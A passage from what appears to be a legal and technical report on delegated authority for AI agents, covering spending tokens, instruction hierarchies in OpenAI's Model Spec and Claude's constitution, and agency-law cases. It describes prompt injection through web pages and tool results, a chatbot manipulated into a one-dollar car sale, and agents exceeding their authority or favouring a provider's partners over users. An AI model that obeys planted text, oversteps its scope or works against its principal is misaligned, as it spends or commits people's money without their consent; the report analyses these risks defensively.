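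Of the designs discussed here, this one comes closest to the tracing procedure for a company's purchases, because it connects the agent's permission to the source of the manager's authority. But Blackburn and colleagues report no tests of it, and they acknowledge that it would not stop an authorised person who has been deceived, employees who conspire, or an attacker who controls the agent while it can still use its key. It also depends on the accuracy of the company's record, so if a clerk mistakenly enters Jane's limit as $1,000,000, every later check will rely on that figure.

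### The containment rule and shared limits

Most of these designs require attenuation, meaning that an agent can delegate no more authority than it has. If S₀ is the manager's authority, S₁ the agent's and S₂ the sub-agent's, then S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls this a "permission ceiling" and proposes checking each new grant against every grant above it.

The rule applies to every part of the grant. Suppose the furniture maker's agent may buy any fittings for up to £3,000. It could let a sub-agent buy hinges for up to £1,000, but not for up to £4,000, even though hinges are a narrower category than fittings.

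Agents can obey this rule and still overspend together. Suppose an agent has £10,000 for the hotel job and starts two sub-agents, A and B, that share this budget. At the same moment, each finds £7,000 of goods to buy.

| Event | If agents check, then spend | If agents reserve, then spend |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for £7,000 | A sees £10,000 available | The system reserves £7,000 for A, leaving £3,000 |
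| B asks for £7,000 | B also sees £10,000 available | The system refuses, because only £3,000 is left |
| A places its order | Total spent: £7,000 | Total spent: £7,000 |
| B tries to order | Total spent: £14,000 | No order |

Neither sub-agent had a limit above £10,000, so both grants satisfied the containment rule, which compares each grant with the one above it and does not add the grants together. A running total does not help if both agents read it before either updates it.

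The remedy is to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The system approves a request only if

amount spent + amount reserved + new request ≤ limit.

For A, the sum is 0 + 0 + £7,000, which is within the limit. For B, it is 0 + £7,000 + £7,000, or £14,000, so the system refuses.

The company could instead give each sub-agent its own £5,000. That is simpler and equally safe, but then neither could make a £7,000 purchase that the budget covers.

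If the merchant rejects A's order, the system should release the reserved £7,000 so that B can use it. If the connection fails just after A sends the order, the merchant may or may not have accepted it. The system should keep the reservation and check with the merchant before trying again, or the company may buy the goods twice. All spending from the budget has to go through the same system, because a sub-agent with a separate company card could spend money that the system still counts as available.

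### What a valid token cannot show

South and colleagues suggest that verifiable delegation would let third parties confirm an agent's authority automatically, and so rely less on apparent authority. They can confirm the permission in the token this way, but a token can pass every technical check even though the agent has no authority for the act, for any of three reasons.

**The person who made the grant may not have had the power to make it.** The merchant's server checks the purchasing manager's login but not the board resolution behind the manager's job. The Authority Protocol reduces this risk by consulting the company's record, but somebody still has to confirm that the board validly adopted what the record contains.

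**The law may not have allowed the delegation.** The trustees of an English family trust could issue their AI agent a valid token with the scope "distribute trust money". The Trustee Act would still require the trustees to decide who receives the money, unless the trust deed provided otherwise.

**The purpose may have been improper.** A token that lets an agent pay invoices would also let it pay one for the manager's own holiday, just as Lord Terrington's signature worked on the cheque for his Rolls-Royce. Software can compare a payment with a list of suppliers or a purchase order, but a payment that matched a false purchase order would pass that check.

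A failed check does not prove that the agent lacks authority either. If the agent's token expires at 5 pm and the board's grant runs until December, the agent still has authority at 6 pm but cannot use it through this website until it gets a new token.

A mistaken token might even bind the company. If the company signs a credential with a limit of £30,000 when it meant £3,000, a merchant could argue that the company had represented the higher figure as the agent's limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats it as unsettled whether presenting a credential can create apparent authority. The company should therefore check what its tokens disclose as carefully as it checks its internal limits. Each token should also cite the document behind the grant, such as a board resolution by number and version, so that someone can look it up when a large order or a dispute justifies the effort.

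### Legal documents that software can apply

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that technical standards leave a "legal attribution gap", because they do not establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether someone validly granted its authority. Its proposed remedy, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would connect the agent's permissions directly to legal documents. Its main parts would work together as follows:

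1. An independent public registry records the AI system and links it to an identified legal person.
2. That person signs a "smart legal instrument", which combines ordinary legal wording with clauses that software can apply.
3. Before each act, a program called the legal interlock applies those clauses. It can allow the act, deny it or refer it to a person.
4. When the agent deals with another organisation, it presents a signed credential that the other side can check against the registry.
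5. The system records each decision and the version of the document it applied.

The furniture maker's instrument might let the agent buy fittings for up to £3,000 but forbid contracts that renew automatically. The interlock could check the price with arithmetic, but it might need a language model to tell whether a supplier's terms amount to automatic renewal. An instrument can also refer to legislation, so that the interlock applies the version in force on the day the agent acts.

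There is some demand for a system like this. Banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. *Law at the Speed of AI* quotes Jeff McMillan, a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, as saying that "there are no agreed standards yet for how a bank verifies an agent". An independent registry would at least give banks a common place to check an agent's authority.

However, the paper overstates the gap. The law already has rules on who is party to a contract that an AI agent makes and who must authorise it. A merchant or bank often lacks quick, reliable evidence of how those rules apply to a particular agent. AULA could supply some of that evidence, but registration would not prove that the directors voted properly or that a statute allowed them to delegate.

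Turning legal wording into software is also difficult. A price limit translates easily, but "reasonable care" does not. If a language model applies the vaguer clauses, its answer is a prediction that a court may reject. The paper accepts that a badly drafted instrument could do more harm than good, and that lawyers would need new skills to write these documents.

The architecture would also miss some failures. If two companies' software applies different versions of a shared contract, the system usually detects the mismatch only after the agent has acted. The only restriction on agents outside the registry is that registered businesses may refuse to deal with them, so the benefits depend on how many businesses join. A sub-agent created outside the approved software would have no recorded link to its creator.

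A registry could make some attacks more effective. The paper cites an experiment by Kereopa-Yorke and others in which software presented every source in its registry to an AI model as authoritative. This made the model more vulnerable to malicious instructions planted in those sources than it was without the software. An integrity check and one extra field in the model's response removed the added vulnerability in the affected cases, but the result still suggests that it is risky to treat registered material as safe.

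AULA still lacks a formal specification and a full analysis of possible attacks. A supercomputer simulation is comparing the harm AI agents cause with and without it, and the results are due in a separate paper. Making registration a condition of using a national digital identity would also require new legislation. The proposal is therefore far from ready for merchants to rely on. But a company can already adopt its most useful idea, which is to keep the legal wording of a grant and the software settings together under the same version number.

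### Progress on common standards

Companies can already use OAuth and token exchange, which the IETF has approved as a Proposed Standard, but they have less guidance on how to describe an AI agent in a token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications do not represent the actor consistently across different kinds of token, or provide a consistent way to classify it, for example as an AI agent. It proposes a fix, but it is an individual draft from April 2026 that expires on 1 November unless someone renews it. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft does not show that the IETF has endorsed the idea.

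In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It now accepts feedback continuously. The project is meant to produce practical examples, which would help companies but would not oblige anyone to accept a particular token.

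The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper on identity management for AI agents in 2025. *Overlaying Governance* cites it as an analysis of where OAuth can be extended to agents and where it falls short. The white paper is not a technical standard that a merchant could implement.

For now, two companies can both use OAuth and still record the same agent differently. One might put the agent in the actor field, while the other records only the manager. A company that sends agents to its suppliers should therefore agree with each supplier on how to identify the agent, where to record its spending limit and how quickly a cancelled token must stop working.

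## Deciding at the time of action what an instruction permits

A merchant's server can use a token to confirm that the furniture maker's agent may spend up to £3,000, but the token does not settle whether "sort out the hinges before Monday" lets the agent cancel an order the company already has with another supplier. The model has to interpret those words when the agent acts, and judge whether a message comes from someone entitled to instruct the agent and how much the message allows.

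A human assistant rarely mistakes a line in a supplier's brochure for an order from the manager. But a language model receives the manager's request, the app's settings and the brochure as one sequence of text, so developers label each message with its source and train the model to give some sources priority.

### The order of instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, assigns every instruction a level. Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one.

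| Level | Source | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it inserts | Root rules |
| Developer | The business that builds a product on the model | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using the product | Any of the above |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec, such as those on style | Any of the above, even by implication |
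| No authority | Tool results, files, images, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | Not applicable, unless an instruction gives the text authority |

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. An instruction can conflict with the purpose of a higher-level one as well as its wording. If a developer sets the model up to give cooking advice in a recipe app and a user asks for sports news, the model should steer the user back to cooking, even though no rule mentions sport. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

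OpenAI placed the root level above the system level in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe three further updates up to August 2026, but no change to this order. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour. A user therefore cannot assume that a model will always follow the order.

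### Anthropic, operators and users

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a different kind of document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. This meaning is wider than the legal one.

Claude should trust the three in roughly that order. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot make Claude work against them. Claude should also consider other people's interests, although it does not have to follow their instructions.

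Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, because rules can lead to poor results in situations nobody foresaw. They accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Those advantages matter a great deal for authority, because a managing director who sets a spending limit needs to know in advance what the agent will accept as permission to exceed it.

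### Instructions in web pages, files and tool results

Both companies treat text that an agent encounters during its work as information rather than as instructions it must follow. Under the Model Spec, an instruction in a file, a quotation or a tool result has no authority by default. A tool result is whatever a program returns when the model calls it, such as the contents of a web page. A reply from another AI agent often arrives in the same form. Claude's constitution takes a similar approach to documents, search results and tool outputs. An agent that starts a sub-agent can instruct it as an operator or user would, but what the sub-agent sends back is information.

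If a merchant emails "please confirm and pay a 20% deposit", the furniture maker's agent learns what the merchant wants but does not gain permission to pay. The same is true in law, because a seller cannot authorise a buyer's agent to spend the buyer's money.

A person with authority over an agent can tell it to follow the instructions in a text, and can limit which ones it follows. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop gives its assistant a customer's written preferences and tells it to use them only for style. The customer has asked for a thank-you line at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount they request. The assistant should add the thank-you line but refuse the customer's request for free shipping.

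Permission to follow a text can also be implicit. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's README file, which explains how the project works. OpenAI gives the model four ways to handle instructions it finds like this:

- ignore those that clearly have nothing to do with the task;
- follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk;
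- ask about those that the user may have intended but that could have serious side effects;
- otherwise make a best guess, and state the assumption prominently in the answer.

The label on a message does not fully determine whether an agent may act on it. If a purchasing manager tells the agent to "follow the merchant's delivery instructions", an email from the merchant can set the delivery date but cannot raise the spending limit, because the manager's instruction covers only delivery.

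### Whether a ranking confers legal authority

The Model Spec calls its ranks "levels of authority" and "delegates all remaining power" to the system, the developer and the user. OpenAI has no legal power to buy oak for the furniture maker, so it cannot delegate that power. The ranking determines which instruction the model follows, but whether the resulting purchase is authorised depends on the person who gave the instruction.

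The model's ranking of instructions often matches their ranking in law. Suppose the company's board approves a developer message that limits each purchase to £3,000, and the purchasing manager then gives instructions as a user. The model should put the limit above the manager's wishes, and the limit also takes priority in law, because the manager's authority comes from the company.

A message can outrank another even though its writer has less authority to spend money. If a technician with no spending authority sets the developer's limit at £5,000, the model will accept an order for £4,500 that nobody with the power to buy has allowed. The managing director can lawfully approve one larger order, but if the director does so as a user, the approval ranks below the developer's limit, so the model should refuse the order until someone changes the limit.

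Shared accounts cause another mismatch. A later user message overrides an earlier one, so an office junior's instruction at noon can replace the director's from ten. Both messages carry the same label, although the law distinguishes between the two people. A company should give them separate accounts and have someone with authority to spend approve the developer message.

The ranking can also work against the user. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a shopping agent buys an item for $450 although another seller offers it for $425, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The developer outranks the user, so the model may have followed its ranking correctly, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty.

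A company that runs such an agent can fairly say that its customers agreed to the arrangement if the service openly favours partner shops and they chose it anyway. The company cannot defend a secret instruction this way, because customers could not have agreed to something they didn't know about.

A published ranking could still be evidence in court. It might help show what a user could reasonably expect the agent to do, or that a company knew its settings would override the customer's request.

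### What a legal agent may reasonably believe

Even when a detailed instruction comes from the right person, the agent still has to decide at the time of action what it permits. For human agents in the United States, this depends on the reasonable-belief test for implied authority, which Desai and Riedl break into two parts. Agents lack authority if they did not believe that the principal had agreed to the act, or if no reasonable person in their position could have believed so.

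Implied authority can extend quite far. In *Castillo v. Case Farms* (1999), a federal court in Texas held that a firm's authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to deal with their housing and transport, because people cannot work there without somewhere to live and a way to get to the plant. A principal who leaves an agent a lot of discretion must also accept reasonable choices that turn out badly.

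Desai and Riedl describe the same problem in computer science, where it is called under-specification. The standard theory assumes that a programmer can give a machine a complete objective. That works for a chess program, which can only move pieces, but not for a self-driving car, whose owner may want a fast, cheap, smooth and safe journey without having ranked these aims. A car that never left the garage would be safe but useless. Researchers use the term "value alignment problem" for the gap between what people want and the objective they specify.

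Training can help an agent infer what a request leaves out. According to Riedl and Desai, a model that is better at following instructions is also better at this kind of inference. But the right inference may change with circumstances. A shopper who asks for eggs probably wants them at the best price, but bird flu can make even the best price absurdly high. The agent must then judge whether the shopper would rather pay it or go without.

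The comparison has a limit, because companies mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless in general, while authority depends on what one particular principal has agreed to. In an example that Desai and Riedl cite, an agent told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys a plane ticket to Japan to get the ingredients. The ticket is harmless and even serves the stated goal, but it is unauthorised because no reasonable assistant would think the cook wanted it. Riedl and Desai would therefore also train agents to be loyal, so that they fill gaps in the principal's favour. In their example, a disloyal agent pays more for a record player because the seller campaigns against animal cruelty, a good cause that the buyer had not asked it to support.

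For software, a court could drop the requirement of actual belief and ask what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same messages, calendar and past instructions. That would at least give people who set up agents a standard they can apply in advance.

### "Clear my calendar for Friday"

At three on Wednesday afternoon, the furniture maker's managing director tells an AI agent, "Clear my calendar for Friday." The agent can edit the calendar, send email and manage the director's bookings. The calendar has four entries for Friday.

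| Entry | Effect of clearing it | Does the instruction cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to check the new catalogue | Moves a note | Yes |
| Production meeting that the director runs | Changes colleagues' plans | Yes |
| Lunch with a timber merchant | Tells an outsider that the director is not coming | Probably |
| Timber-grading course, £180 paid | Ends a contract | Unclear |

The organiser will refund the course in full until noon on Thursday and pay nothing after that. A new place would cost £320.

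There is a case for cancelling the course at once, because it is on the calendar, the instruction to "clear" the calendar included no exceptions, and delay could waste £180. An assistant who cancelled the meeting and the lunch but let the refund lapse might seem to have misunderstood the instruction.

But the director may want to send a colleague on the course, or may have cleared the rest of the day to attend it. The instruction is about a calendar, but cancelling the course would change the director's legal position. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and there are reasons for each reading here.

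The costs show why asking is best. Let p be the probability that the director wants the course cancelled. A wrong cancellation costs an extra £140 for a new place, and a wrong decision to keep the course costs £180. The expected losses are:

- if the agent cancels, (1 − p) × £140;
- if it keeps the course, p × £180.

At p = 0.5 these come to £70 and £90. The agent can avoid both by asking the director, who can answer in ten seconds and has 21 hours to do so. The agent should move the reminder and the meeting, and ask whether to cancel the course, giving the amount and the deadline.

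If no answer comes by noon on Thursday, the agent should keep the course and report that it did so. The expected costs slightly favour cancelling, and they are relevant because a reasonable assistant considers which mistake the director would mind more. But the agent's authority depends on what the director has conveyed, and when the chances are about even, it is hard to say that an assistant reasonably believes the director wants the contract ended. OpenAI similarly requires an agent to stay within the agreed scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest.

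The agent should decline if the director has told it never to change paid bookings, or if the place on the course belongs to a colleague who shares the calendar. It should then decline only that part, do the rest and say what it left undone.

A few more words from the director could change what the instruction permits. "I'm ill, so clear my calendar for Friday" makes it reasonable to cancel the course, though if there is time, the agent should first check whether a colleague could go. "Clear my calendar for Friday so I can prepare for the course" clearly rules out cancelling it. In an email from a customer who hopes to visit, "clear my calendar for Friday" permits nothing, because the customer has no say over the director's day.

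### The cost of asking too often

An agent that asked about all four entries would save the director little work. Askell and Carlsmith count needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault, alongside needless refusals. Asking too often may also weaken authority itself. OpenAI warns, and South and colleagues also note, that frequent requests for trivial approvals can teach people to confirm everything automatically.

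An approval given without thought may still bind the person who gives it. Under agency law, authority generally depends on what the principal conveys, so a director who approves a clear request to cancel the course has probably authorised it, even without reading the request properly. This is less certain if the agent hid the £180 cost in a long list of routine changes, so a good request puts the irreversible step and its cost first.

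It also helps to settle common questions before the work starts. Under the Model Spec, the user and agent should agree which tasks the agent may take on, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI suggests recording this scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. Every scope must have an end time, and any sub-agents must work within the scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London without giving a budget. The agent proposes a $4,000 budget, the dates and the account to use, and waits for approval before booking. This single request for approval replaces separate questions about the flight, hotel and transfers. The user's approval makes $4,000 the limit, provided that the user is authorised to spend that much.

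The agent can then save its questions for acts that are expensive or hard to undo. It can also avoid some questions by choosing reversible methods, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them. Payment services may still require a final check. With ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in November 2026, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino version of its release notes. Such a check makes sense for a hotel booking but would be tiresome for a company that orders screws every day.

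Timing matters as well. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) argues that an assistant must decide whether to act, ask, wait, monitor or deliberately do nothing. In one example, an assistant notices a critical warning at work, a series of messages about a school event and a sign that its user has not moved for hours. Raising all three at once would be poor judgement, even though each observation is correct. The director's agent could likewise wait until a meeting ends to ask about the course, as long as it does so well before noon on Thursday.

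### How often models follow the order

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how closely its own models follow the Model Spec. The test uses 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the document. In one conversation, the developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, the user asks for three, and the model passes if it writes only one.

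| Model | Responses that complied with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models did better overall, and Guo and Wolfe report improvement especially on the order of instructions. Part of the gain may come from testing older models against rules OpenAI wrote after training them. Small differences among the top scores also mean little, because even if the 596 conversations were a random sample, a score of 87% would have a margin of error of nearly three percentage points.

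An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, gave each response five scores from 1 to 7, and a response passed if the middle score was 6 or 7. The researchers checked the marking guides against human judgements of sample responses. But GPT-5 Thinking also got the highest score of the six models, so the test would be worth repeating with a marker from another company.

These percentages do not measure how often an agent exceeds its authority. They cover the whole Spec, including tone and style, and give every conversation equal weight, so writing a second haiku counts as much as inventing a fact. The conversations are text-only and mostly involve simple requests, and OpenAI uses separate internal tests for agents that take actions. All six models are older than those OpenAI now offers.

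ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described working agents that interpreted routine instructions as giving them more permission than anyone had intended.

Testing the calendar problem would require pairs of nearly identical requests, one in which the director mentions being ill and one in which the director mentions preparing for the course. Researchers could count both unauthorised cancellations and unnecessary questions. An agent that always asked would do well on the first count and badly on the second. Ferreira proposes judging agents on restraint and timing as well as completed tasks, but the paper is theoretical and reports no results.

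## When an agent acts without authority: who is bound and who pays

An AI agent that misreads an instruction or loses track of a spending limit may commit its principal to something that nobody with the power to do so approved. The act may still bind the principal. The inquiry runs in this order:

1. Did the agent have actual authority? If so, the act binds the principal.
2. If not, did the principal lead the third party to believe that it did? If the third party reasonably relied on that belief, the act binds the principal anyway.
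3. If not, did the principal later accept the act, knowing the important facts? If so, the act binds the principal as though it had been authorised from the start.
4. If not, does some other rule make the principal pay, such as liability for a careless statement or a term in a contract with a bank?

Suppose the workshop assistant's price-comparison agent accepts the merchant's offer of oak for £14,000 without actual authority. If the furniture maker only gave the agent a mailbox, the furniture maker isn't bound, just as a company wasn't bound when the railway CSX sold railcars to a man with an email address at that company. But if the furniture maker has paid without complaint for three earlier orders from that mailbox, the merchant can reasonably believe that the fourth is genuine too, and the furniture maker must pay.

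The company can then seek compensation. A human buyer who ignored a limit might have to pay the difference. Software has no money, so the company would have to claim against the assistant who set the agent up, which is rarely worthwhile, or against the provider, whose contract may cap the claim at a small sum.

If the answer to the first three questions is no, the contract does not bind the company, but the company can still adopt it. Lawyers sometimes call such a contract void, which is slightly misleading because nobody can rescue a void contract. It also differs from a voidable contract, which binds until the party entitled to escape sets it aside. A contract may be voidable, for example, if the company's buyer had full authority but took a secret commission from the seller. The company doesn't have to act to escape an unauthorised contract, but ignoring one is risky because silence can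 look like acceptance.

The merchant may also have a claim against whoever vouched for the agent. In English and American law, a person who claims to act for a principal implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so, and must compensate a third party if that is untrue. Software cannot make such a promise. A court might find that the assistant made it by connecting the agent to the mailbox, but the law on this is unsettled.

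### Accepting the act afterwards

A company can ratify a purchase without a formal decision. If the managing director learns that the agent bought the oak without authority and lets the workshop cut it into table tops, the company has ratified the contract, including the price. If the director thought the oak came from last month's order, the company has not ratified the contract. It would still have to pay a reasonable price for the oak it used, which may be lower than the agreed price.

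AI agents make it harder to establish what a company knew. One agent may record the purchase in a log that nobody reads, and another may pay the invoice automatically. Neither should count as ratification, since only someone with the power to buy the oak can accept the purchase. But a director who notices an unexplained payment of £14,000 and decides not to ask about it may have accepted the risk of whatever it was for. The payment may also give the merchant more reason to trust the agent's next order.

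Delay may be unfair to the merchant, who has to hold the boards while the company decides whether to ratify. The company will want to keep the contract if the price of the oak rises to £16,000 and disown it if the price falls to £11,000. American law limits the company's advantage by letting the merchant withdraw before the company ratifies. English law is harsher on the merchant. In *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), a company's managing director accepted Lambert's offer without authority, Lambert withdrew it, and the company then ratified. The Court of Appeal held Lambert to the contract because the ratification took effect from the date of the original acceptance. Later judges have criticised the decision, and a company that ratifies after an unreasonable delay cannot rely on it.

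### Appearance and public powers

A company that creates a misleading appearance of authority risks its own money. But if an official's assurance could bind the government in the same way, officials could change the law by making mistakes about it. Courts therefore generally refuse to let an appearance of authority expand the powers a statute grants.

The leading American case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). The Merrill brothers, who farmed wheat in Idaho, told the local representative of a government insurer that they were reseeding most of their land. The representative told them the whole crop was insurable. The insurer's published regulations excluded reseeded wheat, and when drought destroyed the crop, the insurer refused to pay. The Supreme Court ruled for the insurer, five to four. It accepted that a private insurer might have lost, but held that anyone who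 deals with the government takes the risk that its representative has exceeded their authority.

The same would probably be true of a benefits agency's AI agent that promised £400 to someone the regulations exclude. In *Pintarich*, the Australian case about a tax office's template letter, the obstacle was different because the officer had the power to cancel the interest but had not used it. The rule is not absolute. English courts sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise it had the power to keep, and an ombudsman may recommend compensation for bad advice.

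| | Company's contract | Public body's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Source of actual authority | A grant from someone who can commit the company | A statute, or a lawful delegation under it |
| Appearance of authority | Can bind the company | Generally cannot enlarge the statutory power |
| Later acceptance | Binds the company as if authorised | Needs someone who holds the power, and cannot supply a power that the body lacks |
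| If nothing cures the defect | No contract, but the company may owe damages or the value of what it kept | A court can quash the decision, and the person affected should still appeal in time |

Government purchasing is closer to the private rules. US federal agencies can ratify a purchase that an employee made without authority, if the official who ratifies it could have made the contract and the price is fair. If an agency's AI agent orders 50 laptops without authority, the agency can keep them only by ratifying the purchase in this way.

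### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

The best-known case on a company's responsibility for a chatbot was decided on the fourth question. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that a traveller could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

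Moffatt bought tickets for C$1,640.36 and applied for the reduction within days, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt declined.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, decided the case in February 2024. It treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove that:

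- Air Canada owed a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue;
- it had been careless in making the statement;
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it;
- the reliance had caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the difference in fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

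The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not decide whether the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules, so the case does not establish that a chatbot bound a company to a contract. Whether a claim rests on contract or misrepresentation can affect how much a customer recovers. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price without the chatbot's reply, and so lost money by relying on it. A customer who would have bought the same tickets anyway might have recovered nothing for misrepresentation, but would have been entitled to the discount under a contract.

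The requirement of reasonable reliance also protects companies. In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with everything, then got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe. The dealer did not honour the deal. Someone who manipulates a chatbot into making an absurd promise cannot reasonably believe that the dealer authorised it.

*Moffatt* does not bind other courts, but others have taken a similar view of responsibility. Two weeks after that decision, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information service liable after its automated system wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The lack of human involvement was no defence. According to CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants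 who built, changed or used an AI system from blaming it for the harm. A defendant can still argue that the claimant's loss had another cause.

### *Mobley v Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

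American discrimination laws mainly regulate employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed Mobley's claim against Workday to proceed on that basis. Earlier cases had treated an outside company as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated one of its traditional functions to it, and rejecting applicants is such a function. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote. A spreadsheet supplier would not be an agent merely because an employer used its product to sort candidates. The judge rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged that it found workers for employers.

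The agent in this reasoning is Workday the company, not its software, so *Mobley* is compatible with the Restatement's view that a program is only an instrument. But it gives suppliers reason to worry about how much of a decision their products make.

In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward as a collective action, open to applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had screened out since September 2020. The certification was preliminary, so Workday could ask the court to break up the group after both sides gathered evidence. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

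### A $900 purchase under Regulation E

Payments have their own rules. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against "unauthorized" electronic transfers from their bank accounts. Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent a debit card number and tells it to spend up to $300 on a bicycle, but the agent buys one for $900.

The agent had no authority for this purchase. Under the regulation, however, a transfer is unauthorised only if it meets all of these conditions:

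1. A person other than the consumer initiated it.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.
4. The consumer had not given that person the card or login, or had told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer authorised.

The fourth condition is the main obstacle. Under the official commentary on the regulation, if a consumer gives a card to a relative or co-worker who then spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable for those transfers until the consumer notifies the bank. If the same rule applies to the shopping agent, the customer bears the whole $900. The third condition is also a problem if the customer keeps the bicycle.

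Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, considers the issue from the banks' side, using the example of an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with a consumer's debit card. Lande asks whether the consumer could claim to have been tricked into handing over the card, on the understanding that the agent would not buy 260 of anything. This claim would help the consumer because the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the card from the consumer by fraud. But a provider that honestly expected its agent to work has not committed fraud when the agent makes a mistake.

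A customer might also report an "incorrect" transfer, another kind of error that banks must investigate. That claim seems unlikely to succeed if the bank sent exactly the amount the shop requested.

### Whether "person" includes software

The regulation defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, which at first seems to help the customer. If an AI agent is not a person, the customer never gave the card to "a person", and the exception for people the customer trusted does not apply.

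The argument is self-defeating because the main definition also uses the word "person". A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If no such person did, the consumer has no claim and the exception is irrelevant. The result depends on whom the law treats as having initiated the transfer.

| Who made the $900 payment | Is there another "person"? | Did the customer give that person the card? | Probable result |
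|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, with software as a tool | No | Not relevant | Authorised |
| The provider, through its servers | Yes | Yes | Authorised until the customer notifies the bank |
| The software itself | No | Not relevant | Outside the definition of "unauthorized" |
| A thief who stole the card number from the provider | Yes | No | Unauthorised |

The first reading is awkward when the customer has withdrawn the agent's authority. Suppose the customer tells the bank at noon that the agent may no longer pay for anything, and the agent makes another $900 payment at one. If the agent is only the customer's tool, the customer made a payment that they had just told the bank to refuse. A court would have good reason to prefer the second reading in that case, since it gives the notice the effect the regulation was written to give it.

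Liability is harder still to assign when an agent follows planted instructions. If a fraudster hides text in a web page that makes the agent send him $900, the customer can argue that the fraudster initiated the payment and was never given the card. The bank can reply that the payment came from software the customer had given the card to. There is no settled authority on which argument prevails.

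If a thief uses stolen card details, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50, so the bank must refund at least $850. Waiting longer can raise the customer's loss to $500, and a customer who waits more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement may have no protection against later transfers. The customer's carelessness does not increase these amounts.

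The test under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, is whether the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A customer who has given an agent a card to show to shops will find it harder to deny that the agent had apparent authority. But a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, even if the agent had authority to order them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute.

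### The banks' new terms

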